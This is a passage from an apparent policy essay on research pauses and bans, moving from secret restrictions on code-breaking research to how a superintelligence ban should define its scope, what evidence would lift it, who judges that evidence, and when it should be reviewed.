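This objection is strongest when a foreign intelligence service is about to find the same weakness, because a pause would leave defenders not knowing which codes to replace. If rivals are far behind, publishing the method would irreversibly give them something they could not have found themselves. Restricted access is a reasonable compromise when officials don't know how close rivals are. A few researchers can keep learning and warn defenders while publication is postponed. The main weakness of restricted access is that spies could steal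 the researchers' results, whereas a full pause would produce no results to steal. The case for a full pause therefore depends on whether theft is a greater danger than independent discovery.

VandeHei reported that progress in the companies' research led the NSA to warn the public sooner than the companies expected. An earlier ban on that research might have delayed the warning, or left officials to learn of the problem from an attack.

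VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reasons for a pause still hold. The NSA is also considering rules that would let it see important findings first. Because the NSA breaks codes, it may benefit from a weakness that the public would want fixed, so it should not be the only judge of when research resumes.

### What a ban should state

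A ban should name the forbidden ability and the stage at which it takes effect. If researchers can learn what they need from confined systems, a ban on release may be enough. If the harm could start during training, the ban has to begin earlier, and it should list the safety research that may continue. Definitions also go out of date. Winter and Bullock note that California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built R1 on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A legislature could define the forbidden ability in law and let an agency update the tests for it.

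The ban should also say what evidence would lift it. If its sponsors cannot describe any such evidence, the ban is in effect permanent. On the original payoffs, a legislature that put p at 20% should replace the ban with a licence after evidence at least 1.7 times as likely in the harmless state as in the catastrophic one, and allow free permission only if the evidence is at least 3.75 times as likely. Under gamma-maximin, a legislature would need evidence about 3 times as likely before accepting a licence if its range for p extends to 30%, and about 16 times as likely if the range extends to 70%.

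Researchers must be able to gather this evidence while the ban is in force. For superintelligence, it might include measurements of how much safety research reduces danger, because much of Gan's model depends on that figure. It might also include successful predictions of how confined systems behave in tests their developers have not seen. The Future of Life Institute's condition, "broad scientific consensus", is harder to check, and a few determined dissenters could prevent it indefinitely.

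Neither the developers nor the ban's sponsors are well placed to judge the evidence. Independent assessors could estimate the risk if they had enough expertise and access, which is a reason to build Winter and Bullock's institutions whether or not a ban passes. Elected politicians should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. They should also hear from patients and others who would be harmed by waiting, given Bostrom's worry about who will be in charge.

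A review date makes supporters defend the ban again with current evidence. The review should come before the ban uses up any lead over rivals that the country wants to keep, which in Gan's scenario means within 12 months. Developers also need to know the timetable, because uncertainty about future rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability law might be extended.

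The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewers cannot agree. If the feared harm is irreversible, the ban should continue until the legislature votes to lift it, because nobody could undo the harm if the ban lapsed by mistake. If people could recover from the harm, the ban should expire unless the legislature renews it.
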